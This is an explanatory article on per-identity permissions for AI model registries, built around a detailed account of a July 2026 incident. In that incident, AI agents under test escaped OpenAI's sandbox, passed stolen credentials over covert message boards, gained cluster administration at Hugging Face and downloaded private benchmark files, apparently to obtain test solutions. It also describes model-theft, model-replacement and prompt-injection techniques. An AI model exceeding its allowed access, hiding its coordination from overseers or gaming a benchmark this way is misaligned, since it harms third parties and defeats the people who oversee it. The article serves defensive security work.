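# Separating human, agent and machine access to AI model files and registries

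## Model registries, identities and permissions

A model registry is a service that stores the files of trained AI models, keeps their versions apart and records which version production systems should load. Its users include researchers, engineers, training jobs, the servers that run the models and, increasingly, AI agents. Separating their access means giving each of them its own account, with permissions for its own work, instead of one shared token. A shared token is easier to set up, but anyone who steals it can do everything that any of its users could do, and the logs record all of them under one name. Shared credentials of this kind widened the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

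### Model artifacts

A model artifact is a file that makes up or accompanies a trained model. The most valuable one holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It is usually stored with a configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The artifacts may also include an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model to a particular task.

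*Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of how IBM's security testers attack machine-learning systems for clients, distinguishes the model registry from artifact storage. The storage holds the output of each training run, while the registry typically lists only the best models. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the two belong to different services with different permissions, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

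An artifact must be kept secret because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The thief pays nothing for training and can run the model without the owner's usage limits or monitoring, and the owner cannot take the copy back. Hawkins lists several uses for a stolen model, including building a competing product, studying a fraud detector to find transactions it misses, and extracting passwords left in the files.

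A model registry needs integrity because servers load whatever file is in the approved location. An attacker who replaces that file changes the model for every user, and the replacement can behave normally except on inputs the attacker chose. Files in some formats, such as Python's Pickle, can contain code that runs when a program loads them, so an altered model in such a format can also give the attacker control of the server.

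Secrecy and integrity can each matter without the other. A laboratory that publishes its weights has given up secrecy, but the people who download them still depend on nobody having altered the file. An intruder may also be able to change information without being able to read it, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses.

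### What an account can do in a registry

Registries differ in detail, but most of what an account can do there comes down to five operations.

| Operation | Ordinary use | Harm in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A server downloads the weights it will run | Theft of a complete copy; the list of versions also helps a thief pick the model worth taking |
| Upload a version | A training job stores its result | An altered model enters the registry and waits for a person or an automatic rule to approve it |
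| Promote | A release manager marks a version as the one for production | Users receive a version that nobody reviewed, or an old one with known weaknesses |
| Delete | An administrator clears out retired versions | Production systems cannot load or restore the model, and evidence of tampering may disappear |
| Change permissions | An administrator admits a new colleague | The holder can grant himself or an accomplice any of the other operations |

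Promotion is easy to underrate because it may change only a label. *Model Registry*, an undated web note on ways to attack such a service, describes an insider who marks a backdoored model as the latest production version, which customers then receive through the normal channel. A promoted version can also do harm without being malicious. In another of the note's cases, a system crashes and automatically returns to an outdated fraud detector that criminals already know how to evade. Rolling back promotes an older version, so the right to roll back needs the same care as the right to promote. Old versions left in the registry are part of the risk, but an organisation that deletes them all has nothing to return to after a bad release.

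The permissions shown in the registry do not settle who can do these things. Hawkins worked out the smallest set of permissions that would let an attacker steal or replace a model in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, which keeps its files in Amazon's general file storage, S3. For theft, read-only access to both services was enough. For replacement the attacker needed to read and write in S3, but in SageMaker he still needed only to read. He looked up where the registered model's file lay and overwrote it there. At no point did he use a registry permission to upload or promote, and an auditor who checked the registry alone would have put his account down as harmless to integrity. (Model signing, which lets a server check that a file is the one somebody approved, addresses this case.)

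The right to change permissions makes it even harder to count who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer, one has to check not only whether O'Hara is on the file's list of permitted users, but also whether he can add himself to that list, whether he can change the rule on who may edit it, and so on up. A list of the people who can read a model is therefore incomplete unless it includes those who can add readers.

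### Authentication, authorization and tokens

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules that determines which account may do what to which resource. In IAM, an identity is an account that a system can recognise and grant permissions to, whether a person or a program uses it.

A registry should make two checks on each request. Authentication establishes which identity made the request, and authorization decides whether that identity may do what it has asked to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), separates the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can present a valid token and still have no authority for the particular request.

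Many registries and cloud services authenticate programs by bearer token, a string that gives its permissions to whoever presents it. Saltzer and Schroeder's closest equivalent is the "capability", an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof that whoever presents it has access. Such a ticket can still be stolen. In one of the attacks that Hawkins describes, testers tricked a data scientist into a login that gave them an access token for Microsoft's cloud. With that token, they could list the models in the company's workspaces, download one and replace it with an altered version, all under the data scientist's identity.

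The damage from such a theft depends on the token's scope, meaning the actions, resources and period for which it is valid. A token that permits reading one model for an hour is a small loss. The damage also depends on what else the thief finds while using the token. In another of Hawkins's cases, a data scientist's cloud login opened a notebook (a document in which researchers write and run code) that contained the username and password for a separate registry in plain text. The stolen login's reach, meaning all the artifacts a thief could obtain and actions a thief could take with it, therefore included a registry that the login itself had no permission to enter.

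Sharing a token also weakens the record of who did what. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and describe it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". They call a principal that several people use a "protection group". If five engineers and a training job share one principal, the log links each action to the group but not to the engineer or job that took it.

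Administrators usually group permissions into a role, such as "release manager", and assign the role to identities instead of assigning each permission separately. This saves work and makes review easier, but everyone in the role gets all its permissions, including those only some of them need. For a program, administrators create a service account, which is an identity that no person logs in to.

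### People, systems and agents

A registry handles human, system and agent identities. A human identity belongs to a person, who can log in with a password and a second factor such as a hardware key, and who can later explain why they deleted a version. A system identity belongs to an automated job or service that runs fixed code, such as a training job that writes its result to one location or a model server that reads one model. Because the code is fixed, the owner can work out in advance which permissions the job or service needs and deny it the rest.

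*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual service account as one whose credentials a developer created long ago and embedded in a configuration file, with standing permissions that nobody has reviewed since. It also cites surveys by CyberArk, a security company, that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical enterprise.

An AI agent gets an agent identity, separate from that of the person it works for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act, with limited human supervision, to reach complex goals. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why the newest version of a model performs worse than the previous one. With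 no steps set in advance, the agent might list the versions, download two, compare them and, if its permissions allow, return production to the older one.

This is why agents fit neither of the older kinds. An agent authenticates like a program, with a token or a cryptographic key, and can work unattended at any hour. But a system identity is manageable because fixed code needs a fixed list of permissions, and that reasoning does not hold for an agent. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, but they do not offer an answer. Monitoring for odd behaviour also works less well, because an alarm that rightly goes off when a training job does something new would go off constantly for an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same prompt may lead an agent to different actions on successive runs, so its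 behaviour cannot show whether it is the same agent.

Agents can also be influenced by what they read. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox that an agent may be authorized to read, but which may contain instructions an attacker wrote for it. They class this attack, prompt injection, as a way around authorization, because the agent follows the attacker's instructions using the authority of the person who set the task. A model's description page in a registry could contain such instructions too. Agents can also pass work to other agents, which may hold their own credentials.

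Letting the agent use its owner's login doesn't solve the problem. The agent would have all of the owner's permissions when the task needs only a few, and the log would attribute to the owner actions he never chose to take.

Specialists have not agreed on what to do instead. According to *AI Identity*, standards bodies have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads, the industry's word for running programs, because the machinery for that already exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) sets out several designs. One is a service identity with labels for the agent's model, provider and version. Another gives the agent a separate identity that it can use only together with a particular user's authority. The labels would help an investigator find out which software deleted a model, but only the other design would identify the person who asked for the deletion, which seems more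 useful for a registry. NIST has not settled the matter either. Its NCCoE, the centre behind the concept paper, still lists the project's status as soliciting comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", has replaced AI in the page's wording).

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Once every user of the registry has its own identity, someone has to decide what each may do. The standard rule is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error, and leave investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission.

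Control AC-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US agencies draw their security requirements, requires organisations to apply least privilege both to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", giving each only the access its assigned tasks need. Such processes include training jobs and agents. An optional addition, AC-6(8), applies even more directly to agents because it bars designated software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. Without that limit, an agent that can read every model and takes instructions from any employee gives every employee access to every model. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the US government's requirements for the cloud services it buys, extends the limit to all software except explicitly documented exceptions.

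Least privilege limits access to what a job requires, while separation of duties concerns how an organisation divides work into jobs. The best-known statement of separation of duties in computer security comes from Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems guarded mainly against disclosure, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, which are failures of integrity. Businesses had long guarded against both in their bookkeeping by splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each. If one employee authorises a purchase, another records that the goods arrived and a third approves the payment, nobody can invent a purchase and pocket the money without an accomplice.

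Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the NIST catalogue. An organisation must identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and define access authorizations to support it. In the accompanying discussion, NIST gives the purpose as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion" and includes the requirement that people who administer access should not also administer the audit. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. The SageMaker attack illustrates this, since separating upload from promotion inside the registry achieves little if the uploader can overwrite the approved file in the underlying storage.

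AC-5 is about individuals, where AC-6 also covers processes, and with agents in the picture the difference is easy to trip over. If an engineer uploads a version under her own name and her agent approves it under the agent's, the registry has recorded two identities, but one person controlled both steps. Separate accounts are necessary for separation of duties, and they do not amount to it. (The control wording above is that of Revision 5, from 2020. NIST (2025) has since issued Release 5.2.0, which revises the discussion sections of some controls, so anyone preparing an audit should take the text from the current release.)

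Access to a registry can satisfy least privilege and still violate separation of duties. Suppose a company has forty models in its registry, and its release manager has permissions on only one, the fraud detector. She can upload a version of it and promote it. Her job consists of exactly those tasks, so her permissions satisfy least privilege. But she can put an altered model into production alone, and so can anyone who steals her token.

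Least privilege would not have taken either of the two permissions away from her, because her job as written needs both. Somebody would first have to decide that releasing a model is work for two people, and least privilege gives no reason to decide that.

Suppose the company makes that change carelessly. One employee can upload but not promote, another can promote but not upload, and the administrator lets both read everything to avoid complaints. No single person can release an altered model any more, but a thief who takes either token can copy all forty models, whereas the release manager's token would have let the thief copy one at most. To satisfy both rules, the administrator has to limit both employees to the fraud detector and ensure that neither can write to the storage that holds the approved file.

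## How shared credentials widened the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the solutions. The agents exploited software flaws to escape OpenAI's test environment and enter Hugging Face's systems. There, they advanced mostly by reading credentials and using them. Several of those credentials were shared or granted far too much access.

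Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline, which several security writers have summarised. OpenAI later gave its own account in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The companies' accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some details. Some independent evidence comes from traces the agents left on public services. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses these traces to reconstruct the behaviour of about 700 agents.

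### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI ran each test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. By design, many research workloads used the same credential to access the store. Sharing a credential looks harmless for ordinary software packages, since every workload needs to read much the same files.

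OpenAI's timeline calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, but it also allowed writing, so anyone who relied on the label would have underestimated the access it gave. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI says that this required no vulnerability, only the shared credential. Two workloads with no permitted way to communicate could exchange messages because each could write where the other could read.

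On 26 June, agents used the same shared credential to obtain a valid administrator token by exploiting a flaw in an old part of Artifactory that renews tokens. They created two administrator accounts and later ran programs on Artifactory's server. Any workload that held the shared credential could have used the same flaw to gain administrator access to a service on which the other workloads depended.

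Separate credentials would probably not have prevented this, because each workload would still have needed an ordinary credential, and the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's. But one credential per test run would have made the response easier, because OpenAI could have identified the run that became administrator from the store's log and revoked only that run's access. The agents kept their access for over a week, which the shared credential does not explain. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

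The store failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and removed the shared Artifactory credential from new research workloads. Agents then reached the internet on 8 July through a separate flaw in the rebuilt store, without using that credential, so the credential was not a direct cause of the Hugging Face intrusion.

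Its contribution was indirect. According to OpenAI, the agents that built a new message board on 8 July came from a model trained while the old board and internet access through the store were available. They now wrote their messages in folder names. Over the following days, agents in other test runs received stolen Hugging Face credentials through this board from the agents that had found them.

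The rebuilt store also issued tokens to callers that had not identified themselves at all. On 9 July agents obtained anonymous tokens valid for a year, which is about as far as one can get from a separate identity with a short-lived credential. The anonymous tokens did not make them administrators, and their attempts to become so failed. They succeeded again only on 13 July, when another flaw exposed Artifactory's token-signing key, the private key with which the store issues access tokens. With the key they could write themselves an administrator token. (Other agents recovered a copy from leftover files and reused it on 19 July.)

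### Fourteen user tokens and 41 workers

The agents used outside services without needing their own accounts. They gained a base by exploiting a security-benchmark application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left accessible without a login. They used an account at another company for storage, with credentials that somebody had exposed on a public site. The application and the account both had legitimate owners, so the traffic would not have looked like that of a newly created account.

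On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens to the message board. These were bearer tokens, so every agent that read the board could use the same 14 identities.

A user's write token lets its holder publish a dataset on Hugging Face but not enter the company's production systems. Hugging Face's own programs, the dataset server workers, then open that dataset, for instance to show its first rows on the site. The workers run under Hugging Face's identities and permissions, so the agents could use a user's upload rights to reach whatever the workers could read.

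Early on 11 July, an agent published a dataset that made the worker opening it return files from its own machine. These included the worker's environment, the settings a program receives when it starts, which contained production credentials. The agent had not yet run any code at Hugging Face. Within half an hour the credentials were on the message board. That afternoon the agents exploited another flaw in how datasets were handled to run commands on a worker, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

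Narrower user tokens would have offered limited protection. A read-only token could not have published the dataset, but uploading is an ordinary user right, and the agents needed only one account that had it. Swarm traces found that agents also tried to build programs to solve the CAPTCHAs that websites use to block automated sign-ups. The production credentials in the worker's environment were a more serious weakness, because any flaw that let an outsider read that environment would have exposed them.

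Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the agents also found a static password for an internal database. They read the database but never wrote to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

### From a worker to the clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many machines. Each machine is called a node, and a group of centrally managed nodes is called a cluster. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, the smallest units it uses for this purpose. A program in a pod usually runs under a service account. Someone who controls the pod can use that account and may also find credentials that belong to the node.

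Narrow permissions limited what one agent could learn with a machine's credentials. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, ran code on a production worker and obtained temporary credentials for the node underneath. Kubernetes accepted the credentials as the node's and let the agent read information about that node and its pod, but denied its requests for wider listings and for the secrets stored in the cluster. OpenAI reports no further progress by that agent from those credentials.

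Other agents, which used an unreleased OpenAI research model, got past the same kind of limit through another account. According to noze's summary, they used node credentials to request new tokens for service accounts. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* says these accounts belonged to a storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks, and that the tokens remained valid for 24 hours. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, so the agents started one with access to its node's whole file system. This gave them root, or unrestricted control of the machine. They then spread to eleven nodes, with pods that restarted themselves.

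OpenAI gives a slightly different account of how an agent gained root, saying that it entered a privileged program already running on the node. Both accounts may be correct, since the agents worked in many separate runs. In either case, the node's identity had no permission to read the cluster's secrets, but it could obtain tokens for accounts with wider rights. An administrator who checked only what the node could read would have underestimated what an intruder could do with its credential.

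The agents next read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys for programs. One production object held 136 keys. Kubernetes ordinarily grants permission to read a secret object as a whole, so an account that needed one key would have received the other 135 too. Storing keys together in this way has much the same effect as sharing a token, even if every key belongs to a different service.

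trackr.live reports that the secrets included a key to the company's private network and the credential for an internal connector, a service through which other systems gain access to clusters. Hugging Face used the same connector credential across clusters. In addition, a provisioning error had placed the connector's account in a Kubernetes group named system:masters. Kubernetes skips its permission checks for members of this group and gives them full control, as raesene (2024) explains in a blog post on administrator credentials. An administrator cannot narrow such an account by editing its roles, because Kubernetes never consults them.

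Aqua Security, which sells protection for such systems, therefore advises against putting any user in the group. It adds that Kubernetes cannot revoke a member's credential if it is a client certificate. Sharing a credential and giving it too many rights are separate mistakes, and here each made the other worse. If Hugging Face had used a different credential for each cluster, stealing one with administrator rights would have exposed only that cluster, and if the shared credential had carried few rights, the agents could have done little in the several clusters they reached.

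Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about how much access the agents gained. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face says that the agent held cluster-admin on two clusters within one second. noze reports "several" clusters. OpenAI says that the agent gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another, but it also describes administrative and host-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters". In its detailed account, OpenAI says that the agent used the connector's credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access".

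That last phrase is puzzling, since an administrator can write as well as read. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that OpenAI is describing what the agents demonstrably did, while Hugging Face is counting what their credentials permitted. Hugging Face's wider count is the safer basis for deciding which clusters to rebuild and which credentials to replace, because an intruder may have used a permission without leaving a record.

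### Keys to the network, the files and the code

The private-network key was labelled for automated build jobs but was not tied to a particular build machine. The agents used it to enrol a compromised node and then their outside base at Modal. From there, noze reports, they could reach 181 devices. They also got past a rule that limited access to Hugging Face's code repositories to connections from the private network.

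The agents also found a Hugging Face token-signing key among the secrets. It was different from the key they later stole from Artifactory, but the consequence was similar. A stolen token is limited to its existing scope, whereas anyone with the signing key can issue new tokens and choose their scope, within the limits of what services that trust the key will accept. On 12 July, an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account. The agent didn't need the user's own credentials, so even a very careful user could not have protected the file.

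The agents also obtained the credential of an application that could read and write Hugging Face's code repositories. They downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they changed one of them in a separate branch, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the main code) and triggered the repository's automated build process. Because the application had write access, the repository's access checks would not have blocked the change.

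Delinea counts twelve steps in the escalation at Hugging Face. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they issued tokens using something they had already read. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has an obvious interest in emphasizing their role. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches much the same conclusion, that the agents relied mostly on exposed service credentials once they could run code. The companies' own accounts also support this view, though the agents needed software flaws to get that far.

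### The extent of the damage

The intrusion reached cluster administration, but the known damage to customers was small. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, another security benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

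Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on its site). It also checked its container images (the packaged programs it runs and distributes) and its published software packages, and found them clean. OpenAI says that the pull request to the code repository was closed and its branch deleted, without a merge, release or production deployment. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This is consistent with OpenAI's account if the review describes the repository after the branch was deleted.

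The agents were looking for benchmark solutions and had no evident use for an altered language model, so these limits don't prove that permissions protected the models. Another intruder with the same administrator rights and signing key could have wanted to plant an altered model. The clean result shows that no one changed public models, but not whether those credentials would have allowed such changes.

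The agents came closest to replacing a trusted artifact inside OpenAI. Beginning on 9 July, a test workload exploited a flaw in Artifactory to store its own container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any system that then requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had run it, and says the episode did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. It may still be the most instructive part of the incident for someone in charge of a model registry, because the attacker needed no permission to promote anything, as was also true when Hawkins replaced a registered model in Amazon's storage.

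### Which steps narrower credentials would have stopped

Neither company has published a judgement on which steps narrower credentials would have stopped. The table gives an analysis based on their accounts and the commentaries on them. It considers changes to one credential at a time, assuming that everything else, including the agents and the software flaws, stayed the same. A step is marked "stopped" if it would have failed by the route the agents took, and "slowed" if they had another plausible way to the same result or would still have gained a good part of it.

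Blocking one step might not have ended the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face says that most of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder might have stopped for the night after a refusal, but agents can test thousands of alternatives. They are more likely to find the one account whose permissions somebody forgot to narrow, so a single well-restricted credential offers less protection against them than it used to.

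The judgements are firmest for the connector, because the agents' gain there followed directly from one account's permissions. They are weakest for the secret object and the private-network key, because the result depends on what else the agents could have read from the machines they already controlled.

| Step | Effect of a narrower credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential to a message board, May | Slowed | Read-only access would have prevented the notes, but agents built another board after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential |
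| Shared Artifactory credential to administrator rights, 26 June | None: software flaw | A separate credential for each workload would probably have served as well, though it would have shown which run was responsible |
| Sandbox to the internet, 8–9 July | None: software flaw | OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new workloads |
| 14 user tokens to a published dataset, 10–11 July | Slowed | Read-only tokens could not publish, but any one account with the right to upload would have been enough |
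| Published dataset to a worker's secrets, then to running code, 11 July | None: software flaw | Keeping production credentials out of the worker's environment would have reduced what the flaw exposed |
| Storage driver's account to pods on eleven nodes, 11 July | Stopped | Without the right to create pods across the cluster, the account could not have started them; OpenAI describes another route to root on a single node |
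| Secret object to many of its 136 keys, 11 July | Slowed | Separate objects would have required separate permissions, but root on a node can expose the secrets of programs running there |
| Connector credential to administration of more than one cluster, 11 July | Stopped | A different credential for each cluster, outside the administrator group, would have given limited rights in one |
| Private-network key to 181 devices and the code repositories, 11–12 July | Slowed | A narrower key would have reached fewer devices, but build jobs need access to code |
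| Hugging Face's signing key to a user's private file, 12 July | Stopped, if the stolen accounts could not read the key | Narrow, short-lived tokens would not have helped, because the holder of the key can issue new ones |
| Code-repository credential to a changed branch, 13 July | Stopped for the change, not for copying | A credential limited to reading could still have downloaded the four repositories |
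| Artifactory's signing key to administrator rights at OpenAI, 13 July | None: software flaw | The flaw let agents run code inside the service that held the key |

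## Listing every identity that can reach a model, including those the cloud platform creates

Two of the accounts that did most to widen the Hugging Face intrusion, the storage driver's and the connector's, belonged to infrastructure. Someone reviewing access to the company's models would have had little reason to look at either. To catch such accounts, an administrator has to start from the models and work outwards, in this order:

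1. List the model artifacts and every place that holds a copy.
2. List the identities with direct access to those places.
3. Add every identity that can assume one of those identities, run code under it or read its secrets, and repeat until no more turn up.
4. Compare the permissions each identity has with those it uses.
5. Name an owner for each identity.

### Artifacts and their copies

The registry may list one file for a model while other copies exist in the training job's output folder, in the container image that serves the model, in backups and on the laptops of people who once downloaded it. An attacker can steal the model from any of these copies, but to replace it they must change the copy that servers load, or one that a colleague will later upload as the original.

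Cloud platforms also make copies that customers rarely see. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes some on Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. When the researchers deployed a model, the platform stored its container image in a separate project that Google managed for the customer. The platform also stored the adapters of tuned language models there, in buckets (the top-level folders of cloud storage). The researchers copied the adapter files from their bucket. Google's console had greyed out the export button for such models, so an owner might have believed that nobody could download them.

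Uploading a model can create a copy. Google's software kit for Vertex AI put each uploaded model in a temporary staging bucket. In separate research, Unit 42 found that vulnerable versions of the kit derived the bucket's default name from the project's identifier and region, and didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker who had already created a bucket with that name would receive the model and have a short time to replace it with an altered one before the customer deployed it. Customers who chose their own staging bucket avoided the default name, but that bucket also belongs in the inventory.

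For each copy, the administrator should record the model, version, location and whether any server loads it. The administrator should also list the training code and container images, because anyone who can change them can change the next version of the model or run code alongside the current one.

### Identities with direct access

The administrator next lists every identity that can read, change or delete each copy, or grant those rights to others. The cloud provider's permission lists are a better starting point than the staff directory, because machine identities usually far outnumber human ones and a review that starts with employees would miss most of the machines.

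Access to a model often comes from permissions set at a higher level. Google Cloud customers group resources into projects, and a permission on a project applies to everything in it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, when one user registers a model, every other authorized user in the project can access, change and delete it. (Google has renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but the research uses the older name.) An administrator can set a separate policy on a registry resource, but the resource still inherits the project's policy. Giving a sensitive model its own short list of readers therefore does not exclude people who can read it through the project.

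The inventory should list the actions each identity can take, because the names of roles and policies can mislead. OpenAI's "reader" credential, for example, had permission to write. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) examines an Amazon policy named AmazonSageMakerModelRegistryFullAccess, whose name suggests that it covers only the model registry. The policy allowed its holder to put a certain label on any group of resources in the customer's Amazon account and then alter or delete that group, even if the group was unrelated to machine learning.

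### Reach as a path through a graph

An attacker can sometimes reach a model through an identity that has no permission on it. In one attack that Hawkins describes, the attacker finds an access token for a company's code repositories on a shared drive. The token gives no rights in SageMaker, but the attacker can use it to change a training script. When SageMaker fetches and runs the script, the attacker gains control of the training machine. Such machines often hold credentials for a model registry or a company's data stores in their environment settings. A list of direct grants would show the token as having no access to any model.

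A graph represents such routes. Each identity is a point. An arrow runs from identity i to identity j if whoever controls i can also act as j, for one of these reasons:

- i may assume j's role or request a token for j
- i can run code on a machine where j's credentials are available
- i can read a password, key or token that belongs to j
- i can replace a model file that runs code when a server loads it, and the server runs as j.

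Let A(i) be the set of actions on artifacts that the organisation has granted directly to i. The reach of i, R(i), is the union of A(i) and the sets A(j) for every identity j reachable from i by following arrows. R(i) is larger than A(i) whenever any of those identities has been granted actions outside A(i). A credential that several systems store, like Hugging Face's connector credential, adds an arrow from each of those systems.

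To compute R(i), the administrator starts with i's direct permissions, adds those of every identity one arrow away, then two arrows away, and continues until a round reaches no new identities. When there are hundreds of identities and only a few valuable models, it is less work to start from the models. For each one, she lists the identities that can read it, then those that can act as any of them, and so on.

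A graph built from roles alone can also show access that an identity doesn't have. In *Double Agent*, a study for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) stole the token of an identity that Vertex AI creates by default. The identity's role allowed it to obtain tokens for other accounts, which would have added many arrows to the graph. But the stolen token had a limited scope, and Google's cloud blocked those operations. The administrator should mark such an arrow as doubtful until someone has tested it, since a later change to the token's scope would make the access real.

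### Eight teams and one write token

Suppose eight teams each own five models and run six automated jobs, for a total of 40 models and 48 jobs. If all the jobs share one write token, the company has in effect granted 48 × 40 = 1,920 job-model write permissions, and a thief who steals the token from any job can alter all 40 models.

In most teams, only one of the six jobs, the one that publishes finished models, needs to write to the registry. The others might prepare data, run tests or produce reports. If only each team's publishing job may write, and only to its own team's five models, 8 × 5 = 40 permissions remain. A thief who steals one job's credential can then alter at most five models. Since 40 of the 48 credentials can't write at all, the average number of models a thief can alter is 8 × 5 ÷ 48, or about 0.83. This average assumes that every credential is equally likely to be stolen,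 so it understates the risk if the thief knows which job publishes.

The new figures count direct grants, so they are correct only if the graph has no other arrows. The table shows how quickly some common arrangements undo the gain.

| Arrangement | Job-model pairs with write access | Most models one stolen credential reaches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One write token for all 48 jobs | 1,920 | 40 | 40 |
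| Only publishing jobs may write, each to its own team's models | 40 | 5 | 0.83 |
| The same, but every job can change the code its team's publishing job runs | 240 | 5 | 5 |
| The same as the second row, but all jobs run in one cloud project under a default identity that can write to all its storage | 1,920 | 40 | 40 |
| The same as the fourth row, but with a separate project for each team | 240 | 5 | 5 |

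The registry's permissions are as narrow in the fourth row as in the second, so an auditor who looked only at the registry would count 40. The actual count is back to the original 1,920 because the default identity can overwrite the model files in storage. Separate projects help because a default identity usually has permissions on only one project.

The calculation covers only write access. If all 48 jobs can still read all 40 models, a thief who steals any one job's credential can copy every model, so the administrator needs to repeat the calculation for read access.

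### Permissions in use, and an owner for each identity

Comparing the permissions granted with those used depends on logs, which cannot tell the 48 jobs apart while they share a token. The administrator may therefore have to start by giving each job its own identity with broad permissions, then narrow those permissions after some weeks of logging. She should also check that the logs cover reads of stored files. Cloud services often leave this logging off by default, and without it an identity that downloads weights every night may look idle.

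Ready-made roles will account for much of the excess permissions. Google Cloud says its ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a user needs, and recommends custom ones. In its example, a service account has one permission on one endpoint (the address where a deployed model receives requests), so it can request predictions but cannot change or remove the deployment.

An unused permission may still be necessary. A job that retrains a model every quarter will look idle for most of the year, and the right to roll back a release may go unused until an emergency. Logged use doesn't prove that a permission is needed either, since a careless script may list every model in the registry to open one, and an intruder's actions also appear in the log as use. Someone who understands the job has to decide whether the permission is needed, which is one reason to name an owner.

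The owner should be a person who can explain why the identity exists, approve changes to its permissions and order its deletion. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, write that most organisations in 2026 cannot say what their AI systems can access or who is responsible when those systems cause harm. They assert this in their introduction without measuring it, but the 1,920 permissions in the example show how easily it could happen without anyone being especially negligent. NHI Mgmt Group, summarising a security vendor's post from May 2026, recommends also naming an owner and an approval path for each permission to call, tune or publish a model. That is a lot of paperwork for 40 ordinary models, but it may be worthwhile for the few whose theft or replacement would be serious.

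Assigning an owner matters most for identities that nobody recognises. It is usually safest to disable such an identity, wait to see what breaks and delete it later. This doesn't work well for identities that the cloud platform created, because disabling one can stop a whole service. It makes sense for whoever is responsible for the platform in that project to own those.

### Identities that machine-learning platforms create

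A managed machine-learning platform runs training jobs and model servers on the cloud provider's machines. The jobs need permission to read the customer's data and store results, so the platform usually supplies an identity for them. A customer can train and deploy models without knowing this identity exists. Google calls it a service agent, Amazon calls it an execution role, and Microsoft calls it a managed identity.

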